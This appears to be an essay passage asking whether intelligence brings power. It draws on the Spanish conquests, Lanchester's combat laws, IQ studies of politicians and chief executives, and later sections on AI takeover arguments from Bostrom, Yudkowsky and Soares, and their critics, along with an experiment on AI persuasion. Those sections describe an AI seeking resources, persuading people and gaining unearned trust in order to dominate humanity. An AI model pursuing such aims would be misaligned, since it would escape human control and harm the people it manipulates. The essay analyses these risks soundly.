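The invaders of Yucatán had steel, horses, guns and a good deal of experience, since Montejo had sailed with Cortés. The most important difference was probably that Yucatán was divided among many small states, so no ruler could order the others to surrender, and capturing one town left the next free to fight. The land also had no gold to keep discouraged soldiers from leaving for Peru. Kokotajlo's idea that people gather around an obvious centre of power helps explain the failure, because Yucatán had no such centre for a conqueror to seize.

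### Lanchester's two laws

People who argue that a few men can beat many usually don't say how much better each of the few has to be. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester developed two simple models of this, and a Russian, M. Osipov, independently reached similar results.

Let *A* and *B* be the numbers still fighting on each side, and *a* and *b* the rates at which one fighter on each side puts opponents out of action. If the ground lets men fight only one against one, as in a narrow pass, the two sides lose men in a fixed ratio however many are waiting behind. Side A then wins if

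*aA* > *bB*

This is the *linear law*. It makes one fighter who is twice as effective worth two ordinary ones.

On open ground, where everyone can attack at once, each side's losses depend on how many opponents it faces:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays the same throughout the fight. Side A therefore wins if

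*aA*² > *bB*²

This is the *square law*, in which numbers count twice. A bigger side has more people to defeat, and it also does damage faster.

Suppose one man faces twenty. If they come singly, he needs to be 20 times as effective as each of them to match them. If all twenty can attack together, he needs to be 400 times as effective, because he has twenty times as many opponents to beat and they wear him down twenty times as fast. If they reach him in separate groups, the requirement falls between these extremes and depends on the size of the groups. Under the square law, each group of *n* men uses up *bn*² of his strength, so the total he needs is the sum of these amounts.

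| How the twenty arrive | Effectiveness he needs, compared with one of them |
|---|---|
| One at a time | 20 × 1² = 20 |
| In four groups of five | 4 × 5² = 100 |
| In two groups of ten | 2 × 10² = 200 |
| All together | 1 × 20² = 400 |

The equations assume that a man weakens gradually, which suits an army better. If a single good blow puts any fighter out of action, a lone man must be about 28 times as effective as each opponent to have an even chance against twenty who come singly, and about 300 times as effective against twenty who attack together. The exact figures change, but he still needs to be roughly ten times as effective when surrounded.

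The villagers were therefore right to spread out and encircle Nuñez in the meadow, and Cortés did well to deal with some of his enemies separately. This is also where intelligence can help most in a battle. It may add little to a man's physical strength, but a good commander can choose the narrow pass or catch his enemies before they join up, though he will not always get the choice. The Prussian military writer Carl von Clausewitz thought that in the Europe of his time, even the most talented general would find it very hard to defeat an army twice the size of his own. Those armies had similar weapons and training, so his remark gives a rough idea of how small a disadvantage in numbers generalship alone could overcome.

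### Why the laws fail at Cajamarca

Applying the laws to Pizarro's ambush gives absurd results. If 6,000 people came into the square with Atahualpa, which is within the usual range of estimates, they outnumbered Pizarro's 168 men by about 36 to one. Each Spaniard then had to be as effective as 36 of them by the linear law, and about 1,280 by the square law. Some estimates put the whole Inca army at 80,000. Against all of them at once, the square law would require each Spaniard to be as effective as about 227,000 Inca soldiers.

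Steel armour and a horse could not make anyone that effective. The numbers are so high because the square law assumes that everybody on both sides can fight, and at Cajamarca most of Atahualpa's attendants had no weapons. If only one in a hundred of the 6,000 could fight back, the requirement falls from about 1,280 to about 13. If nobody could, *b* is zero, and an armed force of any size would win. The lack of Spanish deaths is therefore weak evidence of how good the Spaniards were in battle.

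The model also leaves out surprise. Lanchester's equations assume that both sides start fighting at the same moment, but Pizarro's men attacked from cover, with gunfire and horses that most of the crowd had never seen in action. People crushed one another trying to get out of the walled square. The equations also assume that both sides fight until one is gone, whereas real armies run away, and the main Inca army never joined the battle. The Spanish had captured its ruler, who soon ordered it not to attack.

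Pizarro needed to capture only the emperor in the square, because Inca government depended so heavily on him and the civil war had left many people unwilling to rescue him. The same ambush against a Maya town would have given Pizarro control of only that town.

Open fighting is a better test of equipment. In 1536 a new Inca ruler, Manco, rebelled and besieged Cuzco with an army many times larger than the Spanish garrison of about 190. The garrison held out with the help of native allies, and horsemen were extremely effective on level ground. But in only about four years, the Inca had found ways of fighting horsemen. Elsewhere, their troops trapped several Spanish relief columns in mountain gorges where horses could not charge, and rolled boulders down on them.

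Accounts differ on how to rank the Spaniards' equipment by importance. Restall puts most weight on steel swords. The online post *predictions questions about conquistadors*, a list of guesses to check against the histories, ranks armour first, then horses, steel weapons and guns. It gives that order only a 20 per cent chance of being right.

### What separated the two sides

Equipment, disease and politics explain these conquests at least as well as superior intelligence does. Some of the conquerors believed they won because they were more intelligent, but their victories are the only evidence that they were. People from the same Spanish armies succeeded in Mexico and then failed in Yucatán within a few years, though nobody supposes they had become less intelligent.

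The Incas' mistake at Cajamarca doesn't show low intelligence either. Atahualpa had scouts watching the Spaniards, knew how few they were and apparently planned to capture them himself. He had good reason to think that 168 men would not attack an emperor with an army outside the town. Pizarro knew that a similar plan had worked in Mexico, which Atahualpa had no way of knowing. The Incas also learned quickly when they had time. By 1536 Manco's men were using captured swords and guns, and Manco rode a horse into battle.

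The conquests show that a small party can take power if it finds allies, arrives during a crisis and can seize control of a government that people already obey. They are much weaker evidence that intelligence gives a decisive advantage, because by Kokotajlo's own account the Spaniards' advantage was experience. His cases bear on intelligence only if a more intelligent newcomer could work out in a few months what the Spaniards had learned from decades of invading other countries.

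## Do the most intelligent people live longer and hold power?

No intelligence test scores exist for Cortés or Atahualpa, but for people born in the twentieth century, researchers can compare test scores from youth with later life outcomes. These records help to check a claim in Patel's May 2026 essay that the most powerful people are not the best abstract reasoners. Patel also rejects the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals. "The physicists are not running the world," he writes, and he suspects that extreme power is less closely related to abstract reasoning than to height.

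In Patel's view, power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the American government as legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Patel thinks Go and Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, give people the wrong idea of power because they reward strategic reasoning and leave out most of what matters elsewhere.

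One reader replied by asking whether Trump would be more effective with 10 more IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence could contribute a great deal to power even if charisma, ambition and willingness to take risks also matter. Another reader objected that Patel treats intelligence as mainly technical ability. Standard tests have a similar bias, since they measure abstract reasoning much better than the ability to work out what a rival wants. Intelligence in the broader sense may therefore contribute more to power than a weak link with test scores suggests.

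### Test scores and length of life

People who score higher on intelligence tests in youth tend to live longer. *Intelligence in youth and all-cause-mortality* (Calvin, Deary and colleagues, 2010) combined 16 studies of about 1.1 million people, of whom 22,453 had died. Each additional 15 IQ points (one standard deviation) was associated with a 24 per cent lower risk of death. In rich countries the adult death rate doubles roughly every eight years of age, so this is about the same as being three years younger (8 × log₂(1/0.76) ≈ 3.2).

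The best evidence comes from Scotland, where almost every schoolchild born in 1936 took the same test on 4 June 1947. According to *Childhood IQ and survival to 79*, the risk of death fell fairly steadily across the whole range of scores, so early deaths among very low scorers don't fully explain the pattern. The benefit may run out at the extreme top. In 2005 Laurie Martin and Laura Kubzansky found no further gain above an IQ of about 163 in a group of gifted Californian children whom psychologists had followed since the 1920s.

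Social class is the obvious alternative explanation, because children from richer homes score higher and also live longer. Adjusting for the father's occupation hardly changes the result, but that is a crude measure of a child's circumstances. *Intelligence and all-cause mortality in the 6-Day Sample* (Iveson, Čukić and colleagues, 2017) controlled for family background better by comparing people within the same family. It used 727 of the Scottish children and 1,580 of their younger siblings, who had sat an identical test at about the same age. A score one standard deviation higher went with a 24 per cent lower risk of death before this comparison and a 21 per cent lower risk within families, with a margin of error from 8 to 32 per cent.

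This makes social class an unlikely main explanation, but siblings differ in their genes and in their early illnesses. Something that harms both the brain and the rest of the body could lower a child's score and shorten his life, even if low intelligence did not cause the early death. The link is also modest compared with some others. In the same families, women had a 43 per cent lower risk of death than men, about the difference that 30 IQ points would predict.

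The causes of death suggest how intelligence might help. *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death* (Calvin, Batty and colleagues, 2017) followed nearly 66,000 of the children tested in 1947. Higher scorers were less likely to die of heart disease, stroke, injuries, dementia and smoking-related cancers. In 2003, Michelle Taylor and colleagues had studied an older group of Scots, born in 1921. Childhood scores did not predict who took up smoking, but higher scorers were more likely to quit. This is what we would expect if intelligence helps people act on new information. If so, the benefit depends on somebody discovering that cigarettes kill, which no smoker could have worked out alone.

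Living longer doesn't necessarily mean having more descendants, because in rich countries most people die after they have finished having children. Martin Kolk and Kieron Barclay reported in 2019 that Swedish men with higher intelligence test scores had slightly more children, mainly because the lowest scorers had so few. Several studies elsewhere, especially of women, have found that higher scorers had fewer children.

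### Politicians and chief executives

Sweden is also the best place to compare intelligence with power, because for decades its army tested nearly every young man. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 with records of everyone who stood for municipal or national office. On a scale from 1 to 9, the average man scored 5.1. Unsuccessful candidates for municipal councils averaged 5.6, elected councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. The average member of parliament scored higher than about four men in five.

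Family background explains only part of this. Councillors also outscored their own brothers, and that gap was 70 per cent as large as the gap between councillors and the population. Their fathers' incomes were spread almost evenly across the national range, so councillors were not simply the well-schooled sons of rich families.

However, the highest scorers were in other jobs. The army also gave each man who did reasonably well on the test a leadership score, based on an interview about his initiative, persistence and emotional stability. The table gives Dal Bó and colleagues' averages for men in various occupations in 2011.

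| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |

This fits Patel's remark about physicists quite well. Swedes commonly think a mayor has more influence than an ordinary member of parliament, yet mayors score slightly lower on both measures.

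The pattern in business is much the same. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2017) used the army's records for 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some time between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company, with assets above about 1.3 billion dollars, scored higher than 83 per cent of men on the cognitive test and 92 per cent on the leadership interview, and was taller than 74 per cent. Patel's guess about height is therefore wrong for Swedish business, though he was thinking of people with far more power than a chief executive.

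One in six of these chief executives scored in the top 4 per cent, about four times the share in the population. But 31 per cent scored 6 or lower, compared with three-quarters of all men. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits they measured appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. But a high cognitive score was not itself necessary, since some men with fairly ordinary scores became chief executives.

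About 18,000 men in management had a better combination of cognitive test score, interview result and height than the median large-company chief executive, more than 100 for each such post. The gap therefore can't be explained by able men choosing medicine or research instead. Owning the company also helped men become chief executives. Founders and heirs who ran family firms scored about half a standard deviation lower on the cognitive test than chief executives of other firms.

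### Why the top scorer rarely rules

Across many kinds of groups, intelligence is modestly correlated with leadership. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21. It rose to 0.27 when they corrected for the narrower range of ability in many of the groups than in the population. The correlation was higher when researchers used other people's impressions of a leader's intelligence instead of a test, perhaps because people assume that leaders are intelligent.

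A simple model shows what a correlation of this size implies. Suppose a country has a million adults, and the 100 with the most "pull" run it. A person's pull is

*y* = *rs* + √(1 − *r*²) *e*

where *s* is the test score and *e* is everything else that helps, such as charm, family, ambition and luck. Both follow a bell curve, are independent of each other and count in standard deviations from the average, and *r* is the correlation between score and pull. To be among the top 100, a person needs a *y* of at least 3.72, and the average *y* of those who make it is 3.96. Their average test score is *r* times that. With *r* at 0.27, it is 1.07 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 116.

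| Correlation *r* | Average IQ of the 100 rulers | Rulers from the top 1% of scorers | Chance that the top scorer is a ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 0.27 | 116 | About 10 | 0.6% |
| 0.6 | 136 | About 52 | 16% |

At a correlation of 0.27, the top 1 per cent of scorers hold ten times their proportionate share of the posts. The cleverest person is 60 times as likely as the average citizen to get a post, but still has less than a 1 in 100 chance of getting one, and only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of holding the top position. The rest of the top 1 per cent number almost 10,000, so a few of them are bound to combine a high score with exceptional charm or luck.

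The model comes close to the Swedish figures. Adams and colleagues' numbers imply about 145 chief executives of large companies, or one man in 9,000, which is nearly as select as the invented rulers. With *r* at 0.27, the model predicts that the typical chief executive would score higher than about 86 per cent of men, and the real figure was 83 per cent. A modest correlation would therefore produce both the number of clever people at the top and the rarity of geniuses there. Neither is evidence that voters or companies are hostile to intelligence.

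### Can a leader be too clever?

Some psychologists think that beyond a certain point, extra intelligence makes a person a less effective leader. Dean Keith Simonton proposed this theory in 1985. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains the theory and describes the first direct test of it.

In the theory, a leader can influence people who are less intelligent than he is, but only those within about one standard deviation of him, because the others can't follow his reasoning. He also faces criticism from everyone more intelligent than he is. Let *z* be his distance above the group's average in standard deviations, and Φ(*z*) the share of the group below him. His net influence is then

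[Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)]

His net influence peaks at 0.19 when *z* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2, which is 18 IQ points above the group's average. For someone three standard deviations above the average it is only 0.02, because hardly anyone can understand him, even though hardly anyone can challenge him either. The elders likewise fail to understand Nuñez when he describes the sky to them.

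Antonakis and colleagues tested 379 middle managers in 30 countries and asked the managers' subordinates, colleagues and superiors to rate their leadership. The researchers assumed that the people under these managers had an average IQ of about 106, so they expected ratings to peak for managers with an IQ of 124. The actual peak was at about 120, which roughly agrees with the prediction. Fradera's (2017) account of the study adds that the managers' average IQ was 111 and that ratings were clearly lower above 128. The most intelligent managers didn't use harmful leadership styles more often, but their colleagues saw them use good styles less often.

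The study measures what people thought of their managers, not how well the managers performed, according to a University of Lausanne page about it. Antonakis expects very clever leaders to do better in strategic posts, where others judge them on results. Selection may also have affected the ratings. If companies promote people either for intelligence or for skill with others, the cleverest managers may include many who got the job despite poor social skills. Antonakis and colleagues adjusted for personality, which should remove some of this effect but probably not all.

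Antonakis and colleagues mention similar evidence from earlier work by Simonton, who found that the brighter American presidents performed better in office but had won election by the narrowest margins. They also quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb's cynical verdict that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand".

Simonton's theory assumes that clever leaders don't simplify what they say. Antonakis and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that simplifying can seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. If a leader could explain himself simply without putting anyone off, the limit on whom he could influence would disappear, and the theory would imply that more intelligence always helps, though by less and less. Intelligence can help people explain hard ideas in plain words, so the theory describes a common failing of clever people better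 than a fixed limit on their influence.

### Clever countries and firms

Patel thinks intelligence benefits groups more than individuals. He relies on the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ only modestly predicts their income, while a country's average IQ strongly predicts its success. Patel says this is because a person's intelligence also benefits others, since smarter societies save and cooperate more and can coordinate to build things like semiconductors.

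Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, the Cornish engineer who invented a high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty and lies in an unmarked grave. Patel writes that having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Trevithick's life shows that an inventor can be extremely useful to his country and get little in return. His life is weaker evidence that such people helped build the empire, because Britain had taken control of Bengal before he was born in 1771. We also do not know that Britain had more people of his ability than other countries. Britain had deep mines that needed pumping and nearly a century of earlier steam engines to learn from, so equally clever people elsewhere had less to build on.

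The difference between the two correlations is also poor evidence of spillovers, because averaging alone makes correlations stronger. Suppose intelligence and income have a correlation of 0.3 among individuals, and nobody benefits from anyone else's intelligence. Suppose also that people live in towns of 1,000 whose average intelligence differs by about 0.3 standard deviations. Good and bad luck would nearly cancel out within each town, and the correlation between the towns' average intelligence and average income would be about 0.95.

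Jones has a better argument, which compares how much income rises with each IQ point. In 2010 he and Joel Schneider estimated that an extra point goes with about 1 per cent higher wages for an individual, while an extra point in a country's average goes with about 6 per cent more output per worker. Averaging can't produce this difference, but it could arise if wealth raises test scores, through better schools and healthier children, or if good government raises both wealth and scores. Living conditions clearly do affect scores, because the average in many countries rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change.

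The national scores are often unreliable. The best-known set comes from a 2002 book by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who listed 185 countries but had test results for only 81. They estimated the rest from the scores of neighbouring or similar countries. Some of the test results came from small groups of children who did not represent their country. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African studies in 2010 and found that Lynn had left out many that had higher averages, with no consistent rule for excluding them. Jones also uses international school tests, which have much more carefully chosen samples of pupils but cover few of the poorest countries. People plausibly gain from having clever neighbours, but these figures cannot be used to measure how much.

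Patel applies the same idea to AI. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and doubts that a single AI will simply outthink the rest of the world. A firm can own property, sign contracts and sell things that people want, so it starts with some of the trust and equipment that Nuñez lacked. It can also become powerful without anyone deciding to obey it. This makes Patel's scenario less dramatic than a machine seizing power, though not necessarily safer for the people whose firms lose.

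### Beyond the human range

Someone who thinks intelligence can be decisive may accept all these figures but object that they cover too narrow a range. People differ little in intelligence compared with the gap between humans and chimpanzees, so an effect that is weak among people might be overwhelming across a larger gap. A reader of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replies in this way, imagining an AI a thousand times more capable than humanity, with a great physicist's understanding and a successful politician's feel for people, working as thousands of cooperating copies.

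The reply is sound within limits. Height matters in basketball, even though it is a poor guide to who scores most among professional players. Judge and colleagues' correction from 0.21 to 0.27 addresses a mild form of this problem by estimating the correlation across the whole human population. No such correction can extend the estimate beyond that population. IQ scores only rank people against one another, so they can't define "a thousand times more capable". The reader partly admits this when he calls his terms ill-defined.

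The two models in this section give opposite answers when extended far beyond the human range. In the model of the million adults, someone about 18 standard deviations above average would typically have more influence than anyone else in the country, even though the correlation is only 0.27. In Simonton's theory, the same person would have no influence, because nobody could follow his reasoning. The first model roughly matches the scores of Swedish chief executives, and the second matches the ratings of the 379 managers. The models differ over whether people would still understand and trust someone so far above them, which we can't learn from tests given only to humans.

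## The same argument about artificial intelligence

IQ tests can't measure a mind far beyond the human range, so people who argue about artificial intelligence rely heavily on comparisons. Those who fear AI often compare humans with gorillas or mice, while some doubters cite cats and emus.

### World domination and the gorillas

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the ambitious claim its best-known form for AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). He says that an agent has a *decisive strategic advantage* if its technology and other advantages are great enough for "complete world domination". Intelligence isn't part of this definition, and a country with the only nuclear weapons might meet it. Bostrom also claims that a superintelligence, an intellect far better than people at almost every kind of mental work, could gain such an advantage. It would be good at strategy, persuasion, hacking and research,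 and it might be able to improve its own design.

He doesn't claim that the leading system would always win. If it went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, its nearest rival would probably be far behind. If the same progress took decades, several projects might stay close together. In terms of *P(g, x)*, a fast rise would widen the gap *g* before a rival could close it.

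According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that could have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because a ruler may have to withstand every later attack. An AI that killed most of humanity and perished in the process would never have had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, so proving that an AI couldn't rule the world doesn't prove that it would be safe.

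Bostrom compares humanity's future position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. The comparison is accurate about dominance, but dominance doesn't determine whether the dominated species survives. People have pushed gorillas towards extinction by hunting them and clearing their forests, but they have also protected mountain gorillas, whose numbers have grown since the 1980s.

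The comparison fits less well when it comes to the source of human power. A lone, unarmed human is no match for a gorilla, and people took a very long time to build up the knowledge behind rifles and chainsaws. An AI could learn much of that knowledge from human writing. Bostrom himself points out another difference, that humans get to make the first move. Gorillas had no say in how humans developed, but people design AI systems, test them and decide what to connect them to.

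### Nerds, mice and moon landings

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their central claim is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, they write that such an AI would most likely use up the Earth's resources for its own purposes and wipe out humanity along the way. They add that they don't mean the book's title to convey complete certainty.

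*Isn't intelligence overrated?* also answers the objection, which Patel makes about physicists, that clever people don't run the world. It accepts that many of the most successful people are charismatic politicians, chief executives or pop stars, but it uses "intelligence" to mean whatever separates humans from mice, rather than what separates nerds from jocks. Charisma comes from the brain just as book learning does, so an AI with the full range of human mental abilities would have both.

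This is a good answer to Patel's physicists, because a politician who outmanoeuvres a physicist is then using one part of intelligence against another. But it doesn't show that intelligence is decisive. Yudkowsky and Soares say intelligence let humans walk on the moon, but the Apollo programme also needed about 400,000 workers and centuries of physics.

Reviewers disagree about whether this is a weak point in the book. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies the claim that a superintelligence could kill everyone as the book's strongest part, and asks for a better defence of the other assumptions. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, lists "Would misaligned AI actually succeed in overthrowing humanity?" among three questions that the book leaves open. The reviewers may have different systems in mind. An AI better than people at everything would also be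 better at getting whatever it lacked, so it is easy to grant that it would win. It is harder to say how much less capable an AI could be and still win.

### Cats and emus

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski attacked Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk published on his site, Idle Words. He asks how the severely paralysed physicist Stephen Hawking would get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking could study feline psychology for years and still fail. Cegłowski thinks the comparison is fair because an AI would at first run on a server without a body and have to talk to people to get anything done. He also doubts that a mind far more intelligent than ours could think like a human, any more than we can think like a cat.

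Albert Einstein, by contrast, could physically grab the cat, but Cegłowski points out that he would then be relying on force instead of intelligence, and that the cat might scratch him badly. Cegłowski's last animal example is Australia's attempt to shoot large numbers of emus in the 1930s. The birds scattered, and the soldiers gave up.

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) promised a reply to each of his points. His cat examples are the easiest to answer. Hawking had no special power over cats, but other people trusted him and worked for him, so he could have had an assistant put the cat in the carrier. Most cat owners manage with a towel or some food, and people decide whether the cat will have kittens. Cats are also poor stand-ins for humans because nobody can persuade a cat by writing to it, and today's AI systems have learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

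Cegłowski's emu example is stronger, though he tells it for laughs. In 1932 the army sent a few soldiers with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds to Western Australia, and their commander claimed just under 1,000 kills out of a population of perhaps 20,000. The emus were fast, scattered and on ground that suited them, so a small force with much better weapons couldn't beat them quickly. After the army gave up, the state paid bounties on more than 57,000 emus in six months of 1934, and later put up fences. Emus are still common in Australia, but they never had any power over the farmers, and a similar outcome for humans would be much worse than it sounds.

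Cegłowski also describes a former roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who spent his days playing video games. Intelligence doesn't supply ambition, so a superintelligence might do very little. This is sound as a general point about minds, but it is less comforting about commercial AI, because customers want systems that keep working until they finish a task. Even a modest task can give a system a reason to seek money, computing power or cooperation.

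### What thinking cannot replace

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. In a 2017 essay, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", he argued that nobody, however clever, could work out how the human body functions just by reading everything published. They would also need to do experiments, which take time because cells grow at their own pace.

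Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. They imagine a three-hour shopping trip, of which two hours go on riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. In general, if a share *s* of the work can't go any faster and the rest goes *k* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

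1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

However large *k* is, this can never exceed 1/*s*, which is 3 for the shopping trip.

If researchers in some field spend a tenth of their time waiting for experiments, even minds thinking 10,000 times as fast as ours would speed up the research only about tenfold. But a party that did ten years of research in one would still have a frightening lead over its rivals. Kelly's point is therefore a stronger argument against an overnight transformation than against a decisive advantage.

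Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that *s* isn't fixed, because better thinkers can find the answer in old data, choose quicker tests, run many tests at once or build something that works whichever theory is true. They cite the Human Genome Project as an example of people working to reduce such delays. It did most of the mapping in its last two years and finished in thirteen years instead of the planned fifteen. But even these determined experts cut the planned time by only 13 per cent.

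Their example from physics is stronger, although they get a date wrong. They say eight years passed before astronomers tested general relativity by measuring the bending of starlight during the 1919 eclipse. Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. Eight years fits his earlier prediction of 1911, which gave only half the correct amount of bending. He corrected it by further reasoning before anyone had managed to measure the effect, and the new theory also explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. This shows that a great thinker can learn a lot from existing data, but also that he can be wrong by a factor of two until he has the right theory. Einstein also depended on astronomers who had tracked Mercury for generations.

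Ruling people requires knowing how they behave, which may be harder to deduce than a planet's path. The New Atlantis' *AI Can’t Beat Stupid* argues that people who predict an AI catastrophe are naive about power, because plans that look clever often fail once other people are involved. Nuñez's plans failed this way. But an AI that talks to the public can try thousands of approaches in an afternoon and see which work, so testing people's reactions may be among the fastest experiments it could run.

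### Intelligence, power and normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the debate should focus on power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. Technology made humans much more powerful while their brains stayed the same. They see AI as another such technology, so it can make people more powerful too, and people can decide how much power to give it.

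*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI's effects will arrive slowly, because invention, innovation and diffusion each have their own delays. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, creating a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. In slides on the paper, Narayanan describes a big gap between models and products, since testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

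Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people and organisations to stay in control, partly because a badly controlled AI would make too many costly mistakes to be good for business. People's work would then increasingly consist of supervising AI. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, they regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized", so they do not offer human supervision as a plan for handling a superintelligence.

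This is a large gap in their case, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky mean exactly the kind of system it leaves out. The reply also objects to the step from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is normal technology". Slow adoption of today's systems doesn't show what a far more capable one would do. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that when machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed brains, and asks what they would move to if machines replaced brains too.

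The two sides have since come closer. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article for *Asterisk* with Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster change. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a system that could match people at nearly everything, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagree, mainly about whether and when anyone will build one, which is a question about engineering more than about the nature of power.

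Narayanan and Kapoor did make one prediction that experiments can test. They wrote that AI would not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

### Can an AI win trust?

Nuñez couldn't make anyone in the valley believe him, even about things he could see. Current AI systems are much better placed to persuade people, because they speak people's languages fluently and have read what people say to convince one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well AI systems persuade, from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

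In three of the experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the top performers could win up to £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them, and they could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations.

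| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last figure for the AI's lead comes only from the experiment with the coached debaters, and the others combine all three experiments. No individual human did better than the AI's average once Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for chance.

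In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, while professional fundraisers, whose firm had collected money for this charity for seven years, raised it by 6.6 pence.

The AI seems to have won mainly through speed. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted how much people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were accurate.

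So the experiments don't show that the AI understood people better than a champion debater does. Bostrom counts a mind that works like a human one but much faster as one form of superintelligence, and by that standard the result supports him in one narrow task. But opponents who control the communication channel can remove the advantage of speed, as the researchers did. The rules may also have exaggerated that advantage, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply.

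Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations on policy, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to the AI about the charity gave no more than others when they got another £1 to divide. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would keep the effect going.

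These findings don't settle whether Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is right, because neither changing one's mind about a policy nor giving away 20 pence goes much against one's own interests. But the prediction looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025, when nobody had shown an AI beating experts this clearly.

Even a persuasive AI would be a stranger to its audience. To rule, it would need people to act on what it told them for months or years, including when friends and officials told them otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI might lose its lead to persuaders whom the audience already knows. They write that influence could become concentrated among those who can afford the best systems, or among the companies that build them and decide what they will argue for. But they add that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.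 In all these cases the AI would be helping people gain influence rather than ruling them itself.

AI systems can also earn trust slowly by giving useful answers that people can check, which is what Hanson thinks Nuñez should have done. But the people in the experiments were very bad at telling whether their partner's claims were true. If that is common, an AI could build up trust that it doesn't deserve.

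### Nuñez's other handicaps

Much of the modern economy already suits software, as the valley suits people who cannot see. Banks, shops, laboratories and government offices accept instructions as text, so an AI can do a great deal without a body, though power stations, mines and building sites still need physical labour. People can redesign the places where AI works, for example by asking for proof of identity before a conversation or a payment. Hackenburg and colleagues expect more of these checks as AI becomes more powerful. People can make some changes, such as resetting a password, in a minute, far faster than the villagers adapted their valley over generations.

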